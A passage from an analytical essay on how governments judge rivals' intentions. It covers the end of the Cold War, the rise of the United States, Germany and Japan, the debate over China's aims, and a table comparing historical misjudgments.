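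Weinberger did not change his mind about Soviet intentions. In 1990 he wrote that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the INF Treaty he wanted, but that neither this nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had dropped its "long-term aggressive designs". Neither act proved that it had, but he was wrong to give them no weight. Yarhi-Milo considers several explanations, including that Weinberger had met Soviet leaders less often and that he treated loyalty to communism as the most important sign of their intentions. In 2002 he was still pointing out that Gorbachev was a committed Communist.

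The American intelligence agencies, like the British Chiefs of Staff in the 1930s, judged their rival's aims mainly by its weapons, whose numbers they overestimated. They thought Gorbachev was making conciliatory moves because his government needed relief from military competition while it repaired its economy. Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, told Reagan in late 1987 that the reforms were a breathing space before a "further increase in Soviet military power". Gates and Shultz clashed repeatedly, and Shultz came to have little confidence in the agencies' reports.

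The agencies' explanation could justify moving slowly, because concessions with a common cause are not fully separate evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst thinks it 10% likely that Soviet aims have changed, and that each of four concessions is twice as likely if they have. Four independent concessions would raise his estimate to 64%. If he believes that a shortage of money would produce all four or none, they count as one piece of evidence and raise it only to about 18%.

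Not everyone at the CIA agreed with Gates. Douglas MacEachin, who ran its Soviet analysis, recalled a 1987 draft that said Moscow would tolerate any East European government that called itself communist and would not threaten force. Blanton recounts that MacEachin suggested asking what would happen once the East Europeans believed this too, but never followed up. The agency therefore read Gorbachev's intentions in Eastern Europe fairly well but still did not foresee the fall of the region's communist governments in 1989.

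### Bush's pause

While Reagan was in Moscow in 1988, Vice President Bush told reporters, "The Cold War's not over." Bush began his own presidency by reviewing policy for several months, a period that became known as the pause. Officials who wanted to wait could say that Gorbachev might be sincere but might not last. In April 1989, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney predicted that Gorbachev would fail and that his successor would probably be more hostile. In July reform-minded communists in Poland and Hungary urged Bush to meet Gorbachev, and he came home ready to propose a summit.

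Blanton argues that the delay lost a chance for deeper arms cuts. Gorbachev had been offering them since 1987, and by the time Washington was ready to accept, he had lost too much power at home to deliver them. Doubts about Gorbachev's future were reasonable, but they did not clearly favour waiting. If a more hostile government might replace him, Washington had good reason to put his concessions into treaties with inspectors while he was still in office.

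### How Moscow read Washington

Gorbachev had less evidence of American intentions than the Americans had of his. The United States gave up missiles under the INF Treaty, but it did not withdraw from an alliance or unilaterally cut its army. Blanton describes American negotiators refusing some of the intrusive inspections they had expected Moscow to reject. They also turned down a joint statement against the use of military force, partly because it sounded like old Soviet language. Reagan offered to share his missile shield, but Gorbachev never quite believed him.

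Gorbachev's fear of Reagan's planned missile shield eased, because by 1987 he had concluded that it would probably not work and that extra missiles could overwhelm it cheaply. Reagan's evident hatred of nuclear weapons also made an American first strike seem less likely. After the Washington summit that December, Gorbachev told the Politburo that he had once regarded Reagan merely as a spokesman for the most conservative part of American capitalism, but now saw how much "the human factor" counted in international politics.

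*Trust or verification* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) argues that accepting inspections was itself an act of trust, because a government that opens its bases makes itself vulnerable. It holds that Gorbachev accepted them because he had come to see the United States as more trustworthy. This reverses the common view that governments verify because they do not trust each other. But Gorbachev did not need to be very sure of Reagan's intentions. If he had been wrong, thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons would still have deterred an invasion, so he could accept a risk that a weaker or non-nuclear state could not.

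### Signals, ideology or weakness

Kydd uses Gorbachev's policy to illustrate his theory of costly signals. The sequence fits the theory quite well, since the proposals of 1985 and 1986, which sacrificed little, persuaded few Americans, and the larger sacrifices of 1987 and 1988 persuaded more. The theory is less able to explain Weinberger, whom none of these signals persuaded, or Reagan's trust in friendly talk. *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, refines the theory by arguing that American officials believed a signal when Soviet leaders had taken a political risk at home to send it.

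Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, compared the dates on which leading members of the Reagan and Bush administrations changed their minds with the dates of changes in Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics. The changes in domestic politics matched best. He concluded that American leaders believed the Cold War was ending once they thought that Gorbachev held liberal values and that these values would be protected by new institutions, which mattered because they might outlast him.

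The timing of events only weakly distinguishes Haas's explanation from Kydd's. The party conference came within weeks of the first withdrawals from Afghanistan, and Yarhi-Milo counts the political reforms themselves as costly signals. She also finds it almost impossible to tell whether Americans were responding to new Soviet ideas or to the institutions that embodied them. Bush is a slightly better test, because the missiles, the withdrawal and the conference had not convinced him, but by the time he was convinced, Eastern Europe was changing as well.

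Rosato disagrees with both. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* he argues that Washington and Moscow remained acutely uncertain about each other throughout, and that Moscow stopped competing because it lacked the resources to continue. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) give a leading version of this explanation, arguing that a stagnating economy and a huge military burden left Soviet leaders little choice but to retrench. Gorbachev himself gave evidence for it before Reykjavik, when he warned the Politburo that without concessions they would face an arms race they would lose, because they were already at the limit of their capabilities.

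Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, replies that Gorbachev's choices are partly explained by growing trust, which changes in power cannot account for. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, points to Gorbachev's fear of nuclear disaster, his plans for reform and his personality. Analysts even disagree about whether American pressure helped. According to *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev*, Peter Schweizer credits it with bringing down the Soviet Union, while Raymond Garthoff thinks it prolonged both the Cold War and the Soviet regime.

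Part of this dispute comes from conflating why Moscow retreated with why Washington grew less wary. Soviet weakness could explain the retreat even if Americans relaxed because of what they learned about Gorbachev. A government that gives up expansion because it can no longer afford it has changed its intentions, though perhaps not its motives. Its rival then needs to know whether it would resume expansion if it had the money again.

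### Telling learning from noticing decline

Yarhi-Milo finds that the Americans' opinion of Soviet aims improved before their estimate of Soviet power fell. Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds by the middle of 1988, and they rarely mentioned Soviet weapons when they explained why. Through 1988 the American defence establishment still believed that Soviet military power was growing and that the Warsaw Pact was ahead of NATO in almost every category of forces. This is the best evidence against the view that the Americans changed their minds because they saw the Soviet Union declining. It is not conclusive, because Reagan had been saying since the early 1980s that the Soviet economy was failing, and he may have paid more attention to that than to the Pentagon's estimates.

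Historians can also look for concessions that a poor but still aggressive government would not have made. Such a government might well have left Afghanistan and cut its army to save money. It had much less reason to let voters remove party officials or let critics publish. Gorbachev hoped that openness would help the economy, so poverty partly explains those reforms too, but it did not force him to risk the party's monopoly on power.

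Decline does not reliably make states retreat. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war instead. The Soviet nuclear arsenal protected the country's leaders as it grew weaker, which may explain why decline was compatible with peace in the 1980s. But it does not explain why Gorbachev chose to retreat when others in Moscow would not have.

Testing Rosato's claim about American uncertainty requires evidence of what American leaders were willing to risk. A government confident that a rival's aims are benign should relax while the rival can still do harm. Reagan called Gorbachev a friend, but he continued to modernise American forces and insisted on verifying every agreement. Bush made large unilateral nuclear cuts only in September 1991, when the Soviet state was collapsing. American leaders did learn that Soviet intentions had become less dangerous, which is more than a strict pessimist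 would expect, but they risked very little on that judgment while Soviet power was intact.

Gates's breathing-space theory could not be tested because the Soviet economy did not recover. Orhan Irfan, reviewing *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, raises a related problem for Rosato. If the Soviet Union was too weak to compete with its main rival, it may no longer have been a great power, and its surrender would then be little evidence of how great powers treat each other.

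By 1988 Gorbachev belonged at the status quo end of the scale on almost any reading, and he was soon giving up more than the status quo required. Weinberger, the intelligence estimates and, for most of 1989, the Bush administration had all raised false alarms. But Cheney had reason to worry about who would succeed Gorbachev. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials put Gorbachev under house arrest and tried to take power. One of their leaders was the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ten years earlier had helped run its search for signs of an American first strike. The coup collapsed in three days, partly because some of the troops refused to act, which Reagan could not have predicted from anything he had learned about Gorbachev.

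## Rising powers whose aims changed as they grew

Reagan judged Gorbachev correctly, but that judgment would have been out of date within a week if the coup of August 1991 had succeeded. The problem is worse with rising powers because their leaders have more options every year. An accurate judgment of their plans while their country is weak may no longer hold once it is strong.

Suppose officials are 95% sure that a rising power is content today. Suppose also that a content power has a 20% chance of becoming discontented in any decade, and that a discontented power stays discontented. The chance that the rising power will still be content after three decades is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%. Complete certainty at the start would raise that only to 51%. Better information about the rival's present aims would hardly improve the forecast, so officials need to know what makes content powers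 change.

Scholars offer three explanations for why a rising power's aims appear to change as it grows. The first is that its leaders wanted to expand all along and hid it until they were strong. If so, evidence of this should appear in their private papers from the years when they were weak. The second is that leaders begin to want more when they can get more. In that case, they should have passed up chances when they were weak that they later took. The third is that a rising power's aims depend on how other states treat it, so rivals who obstruct it may create the ambitions they fear. If that is right, changes in its aims should follow those states' actions.

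The United States, Germany and Japan all rose in the late nineteenth century, but at very different speeds. The figures below are Paul Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing and the warship tonnages that Paul Kennedy gives in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), with Britain for comparison.

| Country | Share of world manufacturing: 1880, 1900, 1913 | Warship tonnage: 1880, 1900, 1914 |
|---|---|---|
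| United States | 14.7%, 23.6%, 32.0% | 169,000; 333,000; 985,000 |
| Germany | 8.5%, 13.2%, 14.8% | 88,000; 285,000; 1,305,000 |
| Japan | 2.4%, 2.4%, 2.7% | 15,000; 187,000; 700,000 |
| Britain | 22.9%, 18.5%, 13.6% | 650,000; 1,065,000; 2,714,000 |

### The United States, 1865–1905

The United States had about a million men under arms when its Civil War ended in 1865, and within ten years Congress had cut the army to fewer than 30,000. American leaders still wanted territory. William Seward, the secretary of state, bought Alaska from Russia in 1867 and arranged to buy Denmark's islands in the Caribbean, but the Senate never approved the Danish purchase. In 1870 the senators rejected President Ulysses Grant's treaty to annex the Dominican Republic.

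Fareed Zakaria, in *From Wealth to Power* (1998), finds that until about 1889 American presidents and secretaries of state repeatedly saw chances to expand and mostly failed to take them. He notes that around 1890 the American army ranked fourteenth in the world, behind Bulgaria's, and that the navy was an eighth the size of Italy's, although American industry was thirteen times as large as Italy's. He argues that a government can use only the part of a country's wealth that it can tax and direct, and the federal government was small and controlled by Congress. As the presidency and the civil service grew stronger in the 1880s and 1890s, the United States began to take such chances.

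In 1898 the United States defeated Spain and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines. That summer it also annexed Hawaii by a joint resolution of Congress, because a treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In 1903 it backed Panama's break from Colombia and got a canal zone in return. The following year Theodore Roosevelt claimed a right to police badly governed countries in Latin America.

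Zakaria's history supports the view that aims grow with power, though presidents' ambitions grew less than their ability to carry them out. A British diplomat who took Seward's speeches seriously in 1867 would have expected an American empire thirty years too early, and would have done better to count votes in the Senate. Zakaria also tests whether the United States expanded because it felt threatened, and finds that it expanded mostly when and where it was safe, which makes it hard to blame other states for the change in its aims.

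The British noticed the change in 1895. Venezuela had long disputed its border with British Guiana, and in July Richard Olney, the American secretary of state, demanded that Britain submit the whole dispute to arbitration. He claimed that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, did not reply until late November, when he denied that the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning of 1823 against European expansion in the Americas, had any standing in international law. In December President Grover Cleveland told Congress that the United States would determine the border itself and resist British encroachment beyond it, and people in both countries began to talk of war.

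In January 1896 the Kaiser congratulated the president of the Transvaal on defeating a raid from British territory, and British anger turned towards Germany. The Cabinet agreed to negotiate over Venezuela. An arbitration tribunal gave Britain most of the disputed land in 1899, but by agreeing to arbitration Britain had accepted that Washington could intervene in such disputes. In 1901 Britain also gave up its treaty right to an equal share in any canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border sided with the Americans against Canada. By 1906 the last British garrisons had left Canada.

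British leaders made these concessions partly because they were wary of American power, not because they thought the Americans were harmless. Lord Selborne, who ran the Admiralty, wrote in 1901 that he would never quarrel with the United States if he could avoid it, because the Americans could build a bigger navy than Britain's whenever they chose to pay for it. Salisbury reflected in 1902 that Britain could have limited American power by intervening in the Civil War but would not get another chance. Britain also had France, Russia and Germany to worry about.

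Britain's bet succeeded. The United States did not attack Canada, and in 1917 it entered the First World War on Britain's side. But British leaders had been right only that American expansion would do Britain little harm. It did harm Spain, Colombia and the Filipinos who fought American rule after 1898, and they would not have seen the United States as a status quo power.

### Germany from Bismarck to world policy

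Otto von Bismarck fought three wars to unify Germany and then stopped. After 1871 he described the new empire as satisfied. His private papers match his public statements, and his own officials knew of no plan for world power. In a note he dictated at Kissingen in 1877, he said he wanted every power except France to need Germany, and the others' quarrels to keep them from combining against it. He acquired colonies in 1884 and 1885 but soon lost interest in them, and in 1888 he told an explorer of Africa that his map of Africa lay in Europe.

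Wilhelm II became emperor in 1888 and forced Bismarck out in March 1890. The new government let a secret treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France. In November 1897 German forces seized a port on the Chinese coast. The following month Bernhard von Bülow, then foreign secretary, told the German parliament that Germany too demanded its "place in the sun". This policy was called *Weltpolitik*, or world policy, and Tirpitz's new battle fleet was meant to be its main tool.

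Tirpitz concealed the fleet's purpose, but Bülow had announced Germany's ambition in a public speech, and British ministers were slow to worry about it. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary and Neville's father, was still publicly calling for an understanding with Germany in November 1899. It was 1902 before Selborne told the Cabinet that the German fleet's composition showed it was meant for a possible war with Britain, and Crowe wrote his memorandum in 1907. A minister who judged in 1880 that Germany was a contented power would have been correct, but that judgment would have been a poor basis for planning for 1900.

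Economic growth does not fully explain why Germany's aims expanded. German steel output was well below Britain's in 1890, slightly above it in 1900, and more than twice as large by 1913. Without that growth, Tirpitz could not have built his fleet. But Germany had the strongest army on the continent throughout Bismarck's years in office, and he chose not to use it again. Other states' conduct does not explain the change well either. The alliance between France and Russia made Germany less safe on land, but a fleet of battleships in the North Sea was an odd response to that threat, and Britain was still making colonial bargains with Germany in the 1890s.

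A change of ruler explains more, though Wilhelm was not alone in wanting world policy. In his 1895 inaugural lecture at Freiburg, the sociologist Max Weber said that unification would have been a youthful prank better left undone if it was the end of German power politics and not the beginning. Weber was six when Bismarck founded the empire, and many of his generation took for granted the unification that Bismarck's generation had seen as an achievement to protect.

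### Japan, 1868–1931

The men who took power in Japan in 1868 inherited treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. They wanted a "rich country, strong army" so that Japan could escape those treaties and avoid becoming a colony. In 1894 and 1895 Japan defeated China and took Taiwan and the Liaodong Peninsula in southern Manchuria. Russia, France and Germany immediately pressed Japan to return the peninsula, and three years later Russia leased the same territory. Japanese leaders must have seen that the great powers held Japan to a different rule from their own.

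Britain saw Japan as a useful partner against Russia and signed an alliance with it in 1902. Japan defeated Russia in 1905 and annexed Korea in 1910. Britain was content with both results, so the alliance survived expansion that a neutral observer might have found alarming. British and American suspicion grew mainly after 1915, when Japan used the distraction of the First World War to present China with the Twenty-One Demands, some of which would have given Japan control over parts of the Chinese government.

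Japan's aims then shrank. At the Washington conference of 1921–22 it accepted a limit of three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, promised to respect China's territorial integrity, and agreed to return Shandong, the Chinese province it had taken from Germany. It withdrew its troops from mainland Siberia in 1922 and abolished four army divisions in 1925. Kijuro Shidehara, foreign minister for most of the years from 1924 to 1931, wanted markets in China rather than more territory. Japan was richer and better armed by then than it had been in 1905, so its aims did not simply grow with its power.

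In December 1924 Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, objected to the cost of preparing for a war with Japan. He told the prime minister that he did not believe there was "the slightest chance of it in our lifetime". In 1928 he persuaded the government to make permanent its planning assumption that no major war would come for ten years. The Cabinet dropped this assumption in March 1932, six months after the Japanese army began to occupy Manchuria. Churchill had described the Japan of 1924 quite accurately, but he was wrong to extend his judgment to a lifetime. He could not predict who would govern Japan in 1941 from what he knew about Shidehara, its foreign minister in 1924.

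Japanese supporters of cooperation lost influence for several reasons. A 1924 American law barring Japanese immigrants humiliated the politicians who had argued for friendship with the United States. After 1929 the Depression ruined the market for Japanese silk, and the value of exports fell by nearly half in two years. Chinese nationalists were challenging Japan's privileges in Manchuria. After the government accepted new naval limits in 1930, a nationalist shot the prime minister, who later died of his wounds. Some of the officers who seized Manchuria in 1931 had wanted to do so for years. The immigration law and the Depression did not create that aim, but they weakened the people who might have stopped the officers.

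Each of the three accounts therefore fits part of the Japanese case. A faction in the army had long-standing aims and concealed its plot. Japan's growing military power made the conquest possible, and foreign governments had given Japanese voters and politicians reasons to think that cooperation did not benefit Japan. To judge Japan's future intentions, an observer in the 1920s had to predict which Japanese would be in charge ten years later, and that depended partly on American tariffs and the price of silk.

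### Why established powers wait

In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein argues that leaders of established powers often cooperate with countries that later become threats because they focus on the short term, not because they are fooled. They usually face an urgent problem elsewhere and can gain from trade or diplomacy with the rising power now. The threat it might pose in twenty years is uncertain, and confronting it early would take substantial resources, so they leave the problem to their successors. A rising power that cares about the long term has good reason to encourage this delay by staying agreeable until it is strong.

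An invented example shows how reasonable waiting can look. Suppose that confronting a rising power today would do a country 10 units of harm. If its ministers wait, there is a 30% chance that the power will turn hostile in twenty years, and confronting it then would do 40 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 12 units, so ministers who care equally about today and the future should act now. But ministers who give harm twenty years away half the weight will count only 6 units, and wait. Ministers who care fully about the future but put the chance of hostility at 20% will also wait, because the expected harm is then only 8 units. Nobody can say with confidence whether the right figure is 20% or 30%, so ministers can easily settle on the one that lets them wait.

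Edelstein's argument fits Britain's approach to all three countries quite well. Britain made concessions to the United States while worrying about Germany, and allied with Japan while worrying about Russia. The argument explains what established powers do about their uncertainty, but it explains less about why a rising power's aims change.

In *What China Will Want* (2007), Jeffrey Legro rejects two popular forecasts about China's aims. One was that its growing power would make it want to overturn the existing order, and the other was that its dependence on trade would keep it satisfied. He objects that both simply project current trends into the future. In his view, power and trade matter, but they affect policy through the doctrines that leaders use to justify their actions and claim authority at home.

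In *Rethinking the World* (2005), Legro had explained how such doctrines change. A doctrine creates expectations, and if a government follows it and the results are bad, critics can say it has failed. But they also need a replacement that enough of them support. If they cannot agree on one, the old doctrine tends to come back. When things go well, people rarely question the doctrine, even if events did not follow its predictions.

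Japan around 1931 fits Legro's theory closely. Shidehara's policy rested on the expectation that cooperation would bring trade and respect. The Depression and the immigration law discredited it, and the army had another policy ready. Germany in the 1890s fits poorly, because Bismarck's caution had not failed. The empire was safe and prosperous when his successors abandoned his policy, and the theory predicts that they would have kept it.

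### What a rising power says about itself

While Legro studies a doctrine's effects at home, Stacie Goddard studies how a rising power's justifications affect other states. *The Authors Respond* (Goddard 2020) sums up the argument of her book *When Right Makes Might* (2018). Most scholars agree that established powers accommodate a rising power if they think its ambitions are limited. Goddard argues that they judge those ambitions by the reasons the rising power gives for its demands. The same demand can appear to work within the existing order or to attack it, depending on whether the rising power's leaders can justify it by rules that the established power accepts.

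Goddard thinks two conditions decide whether this works. First, the rising power's leaders must give reasons that satisfy both nationalists at home and diplomats abroad, even if each group interprets them differently, which she calls multivocality. Second, the established power's leaders must feel that the rules they prefer are under attack, because they then pay more attention to anyone who claims to uphold them. Bismarck satisfied both audiences in 1864, when Prussia and Austria fought Denmark over Schleswig and Holstein. He spoke of treaty rights to the other powers, while German nationalists took him to be defending Germans.

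Goddard therefore rejects the usual view of cheap talk, arguing that talk "is not at all cheap". The two views are closer than they sound, because the reasons a government can plausibly give are limited. Hitler could plausibly claim the Sudetenland on the principle of national self-determination, but he could not claim Prague that way. Observers learned little from his justification while his demands fit it, but they learned a good deal once he demanded more than it could justify.

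In *Roundtable XI-14*, Krebs, Edelstein and colleagues (2020) dispute how much a rising power's rhetoric influences other states. Edelstein suggests that legitimation may be a "politics of avoidance", in which leaders who do not want to spend money confronting a rising power can choose to hear its words as reassuring. On his account, they already want to wait and use the rising power's speeches as an excuse. He also objects that Goddard's evidence makes the meaning of rhetoric seem self-evident, when politicians usually fight over what a foreign leader's words mean. Carla Norrlof thinks many British policymakers tolerated Nazi Germany because they shared its racial outlook, not because its appeals to self-determination persuaded them.

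The Venezuelan crisis is a good test of the two explanations, and it favours Edelstein's. Goddard's American case stops well before the end of the century, and Ali Wyne, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that later American rhetoric was often far from reassuring. Olney's claim of sovereignty over a continent was highly provocative, yet Britain gave way, and other threats to its empire explain this better than anything Olney wrote. The British response to Hitler supports Goddard more strongly, since ministers changed their minds when Hitler's justification failed over Prague. But the occupation was also new evidence of his aims, however he justified it, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

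Edelstein and Legro would also advise a nervous government differently. For Edelstein, the one real advantage of waiting is that the rising power's intentions may become clearer. If Legro is right, years of watching may reveal only the country's current doctrine, which a depression or a lost war could replace within months. An established power would then do better to ask which groups inside the country hope to replace that doctrine, and whether its own policies are helping them.

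### The dispute over what China wants

China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. Many American scholars and officials believe either that its aims have grown too or that it always meant to displace the United States and is now strong enough to try. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) rejects both views. It describes China as a status quo power whose aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited" and that worries more about stability at home than about expansion abroad.

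They based this on what Chinese leaders tell their own people. They used software to analyse about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. Their main sources were senior officials' speeches, the party newspaper *People's Daily* and the party magazine *Qiushi*. They focused on three phrases that alarm or reassure foreigners: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". According to a review on the website of Sinica, a podcast about China, they found that "struggle" referred overwhelmingly to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty.

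Kang and his colleagues argue that almost every issue Beijing cares about, including Taiwan, Tibet and its other borders, dates back at least to the nineteenth century, and that Xi created none of them. According to the review, they add that China has settled most of its border disputes since 1949 and that its remaining claims have not expanded. If so, China became vastly more powerful without wanting more, and the theory that a country's aims grow with its power is wrong about China. Kang and his colleagues conclude that a hostile American military posture in the Pacific is unwise and may create needless tension.

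Critics first objected to the method. In one of the letters that International Security published in 2026, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones argued that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and his colleagues had conceded that China's statements might be empty rhetoric, but they argued that Beijing at least wants its citizens to believe them, since it teaches them in primary schools. Gruffydd-Jones replied that this does not show what Chinese leaders themselves believe.

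Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter essay defending the article, argues that the schoolbooks matter even if the leaders are insincere, because a government that has taught 1.4 billion people that their country is peaceful will suffer politically if it visibly contradicts the lesson. The argument has some merit, but Chinese schoolbooks also teach that Taiwan is part of China. Beijing could therefore present a war over the island as the defence of Chinese territory, and citizens who believed both lessons would see no contradiction. Attacking a country that China does not claim would be more awkward.

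Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, in another of the letters collected by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, argue that counting words can miss crucial evidence. A search for "the United States" will not find the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it attacks the country. According to Minran Liu's summary in Pearls and Irritations, *We want to know what China wants*, Rush Doshi's letter argues that the study uses evidence selectively and treats a lack of stated ambition as proof that none exists.

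Governments that seek dominance seldom say so outright, as a commenter on the Pekingnology essay pointed out. Imperial Japan spoke of a co-prosperity sphere, and Hitler spoke of reuniting Germans. If an ambitious China would deny wanting hegemony as readily as a China without that ambition, its denials can't show which one it is, even if a computer search finds thousands of them.

Chinese official rhetoric has also changed somewhat. Kori Schake, in Cato Unbound's *How International Hegemony Changes Hands* (2018), observes that Chinese leaders once talked of biding their time and of a peaceful rise, but within a decade were talking of the "Chinese dream" and the need for others to accommodate it. Goddard attributes the growing tension after 2014 partly to more nationalist Chinese rhetoric, especially about the South China Sea, and partly to American fears that the liberal order had become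 fragile. She warns that these fears could lead the United States to overreact. Edelstein doubts that rhetoric caused the tension and points instead to China's actions in the South China Sea and elsewhere.

### Old claims and bolder conduct

The most damaging objection is that China's behaviour has changed even if its goals are old and stable. Doshi, Ghiselli and their colleagues observe in their letters that Beijing has acted faster and accepted more risk as its capabilities have grown, and that the article largely overlooks China's clashes with its neighbours. Denny Roy makes a similar case in Asia Times. He finds that China has added only modest new claims, most notably in Bhutan, but thinks this is because the old ones were already vast. As evidence that China now pursues its claims differently, he cites military bases on artificial islands, construction near the Indian border, regular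 patrols around islands that Japan controls, and growing military pressure on Taiwan.

China's policy in the South China Sea has changed, but this is easy to miss because its claim has stayed the same. The line that China draws around most of the sea first appeared on an official map in 1947, before the Communists took power. For decades China could do little to enforce the claim. In late 2013 it began to build large artificial islands there. In September 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise them, but by 2018, according to American officials, it had put missiles on three of them. As Kang and his colleagues point out, China's neighbours have also reclaimed land and put weapons on disputed islets, though none has built on the same scale.

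A government's intentions can change even when its goals do not. Suppose a government values a disputed island at 30 and expects to lose 15 by fighting for it, whether or not it wins. With a 10% chance of winning, its expected net gain from fighting is 3 minus 15, or -12, so it leaves the island alone. If the chance rises to 60%, the net gain is 18 minus 15, or 3, so it attacks, though it values the island no more than before. Kang and his colleagues have good evidence that China's wishes are old, which answers people who think Xi invented them, but a planner in Taipei or Manila cannot tell from that evidence what China will do about them.

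Pursuing an old claim can still mean changing the status quo. Taking Taiwan by force would do so because the People's Republic has never governed it, even if Chinese schools have taught since 1949 that the island is part of China.

The remaining question, which the Pekingnology essay frames well, is whether China's growing power has widened the set of issues over which it will use coercion, or only led it to enforce an old and limited set more firmly. American history suggests that firmer enforcement of an old principle can lead to a wider use of coercion. The Monroe Doctrine was 72 years old when Olney used it to tell Britain how to settle a border, and he could say that he was only applying an established principle. Nine years later Roosevelt cited the same doctrine to justify American intervention in neighbouring countries' affairs. A scholar who only counted references to the doctrine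 would have missed this expansion and concluded that American policy was stable.

China need not follow that course, and its critics can make their case impossible to refute. Liu notes that people treat Chinese military growth as proof of ambition, and Chinese anger at American deployments as more proof. He asks what evidence would persuade them that they were wrong. A fair answer would include China making real concessions to settle its maritime disputes, or going years without seizing a disputed reef that it could have taken at little risk. New claims on territory that no earlier Chinese government had wanted would support the critics.

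Liu also suspects that Beijing may not yet know what kind of power it will become. If he is right, American and Australian policy will help determine this, as American policy helped decide the argument inside Japan. Kang and his colleagues conclude that because China's aims are limited, Washington can safely adopt a less hostile posture. But that conclusion also depends on what China would do if it met less resistance, and they cannot learn that from the speeches they counted.

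## What the cases and the scholars' counts show together

Historians cannot yet check Beijing's files to see who is right about China. For older rivalries, they can compare what a government believed about its rival with the rival's records or later conduct. The table does this for fourteen judgments. "Resolve" or "response" in the fourth column means the government understood roughly what its rival wanted but not what the rival would do when challenged.

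| Who judged whom | The reading | What later evidence shows | Error | Do historians agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain on the United States, 1895–1906 | Ambitious, but safe to give way to | American expansion did Britain little harm | None that hurt Britain | On the outcome, yes; on how far Britain trusted America, no |
| Germany on Britain, 1905–14 | Would not fight for France | It fought | Resolve | Mostly, though Britain had not decided |
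| Crowe on Germany, 1907 | Planning hegemony, or drifting towards it | Ambition and a fleet aimed at Britain, but no agreed plan | Small, since he left both open | No |
| Churchill on Japan, 1924 | No war in his lifetime | True of Japan's ministers then; war came in 1941 | Out of date | Yes |
| Stimson on Japan, 1931 | The cabinet would restrain the army | The cabinet wanted to and could not | Who was in control | Mostly |
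| Chamberlain on Germany, 1936–39 | Limited aims | Hitler meant to conquer the east | Missed threat | Mostly on Hitler; not on whether the error drove British policy |
| Hitler on Britain, 1939 | Would abandon Poland | It declared war | Resolve | Mostly, though some call his decision a gamble |
| Hornbeck on Japan, 1940–41 | Expansionist, but would yield to pressure | Expansionist, and chose war | Response | On Japan's aims, yes; on the embargo, no |
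| Japan on the United States, 1941 | Would answer every concession with a new demand | Roosevelt wanted no Pacific war, but would not accept Japan's conquests | Partial false alarm | No |
| Kennan on the Soviet Union, 1946 | Fanatically hostile, but cautious | Opportunistic, with no plan to attack Western Europe | Slight false alarm | Not on Stalin's fears |
| Novikov and Molotov on the United States, 1946 | Preparing a war for world domination | Demobilising, then trying to reduce Soviet influence | False alarm | On war, yes; on American ambitions, no |
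| KGB leaders on the United States, 1981–83 | Might launch a surprise nuclear attack | No plan to start a war | False alarm | Not on how many people believed it |
| Reagan and Shultz on Gorbachev, 1988 | No longer expansionist | He was not | None | Mostly; Rosato doubts that they were confident |
| Weinberger and the intelligence estimates on Gorbachev, 1987–89 | Still expansionist, or pausing to recover | He let Eastern Europe go | False alarm | Mostly |

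Five of these judgments were false alarms, in whole or in part. Chamberlain's was the only plain missed threat, though it may have been the most damaging mistake. In his 1988 essay, Jervis suspects that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders with peaceful plans assume everyone else can see that they are peaceful. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese knew that America did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders concluded that it was relentlessly hostile. Reassuring acts also attract less attention than alarming ones. American officials, for example, drew few conclusions when Moscow signed the 1955 treaty ending the occupation of Austria.

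Jervis mentions two exceptions. In the 1930s British officials attributed much of Germany's hostility to fear of encirclement, and before the 1973 war Israeli officials thought Egypt was afraid of an Israeli attack. Both beliefs came partly from lessons of the previous war, so whether a government overestimates or underestimates a rival's fear may depend on which mistake it made last time.

Before three of the wars, the important mistake was about how the rival would react rather than what it wanted. German leaders in 1914 and Hitler in 1939 knew that Britain would prefer not to fight, and American officials in 1941 knew that Japan wanted an empire. Jervis thought it worth exploring whether leaders make wrong predictions more often because they misread a rival's situation than because they misread its motives. Three cases are too few to test this, and a better prediction might not have kept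 the peace. Jervis thought Germany would probably have gone to war in 1914 even if its leaders had known they would have to fight Britain, France and Russia together.

### Officials who gave a better reading

Each of these governments had an official who warned it correctly: Vansittart about Hitler's ambitions, the German ambassador in London about British neutrality, and Grew about Japan's readiness to attack rather than yield. None of these warnings changed policy in time. These cases suggest but do not establish that someone in government usually has the right answer and that governments fail to use it.

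But this could happen even if officials were bad at judging rivals. If ten officials each have a 30% chance of reading a rival correctly, and they form their views independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. Officials in the same ministry influence each other, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a large government will often contain somebody who is right, and its leaders may have no good way to tell who that is.

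Dissenters were not reliably right either. Weinberger wrongly rejected Reagan's new view of Gorbachev. A minister who always followed the most alarmed adviser would have done well in 1934 and badly in 1988. According to Jervis, even the opponents of appeasement failed to see that only war would stop Hitler.

### What the surveys measured

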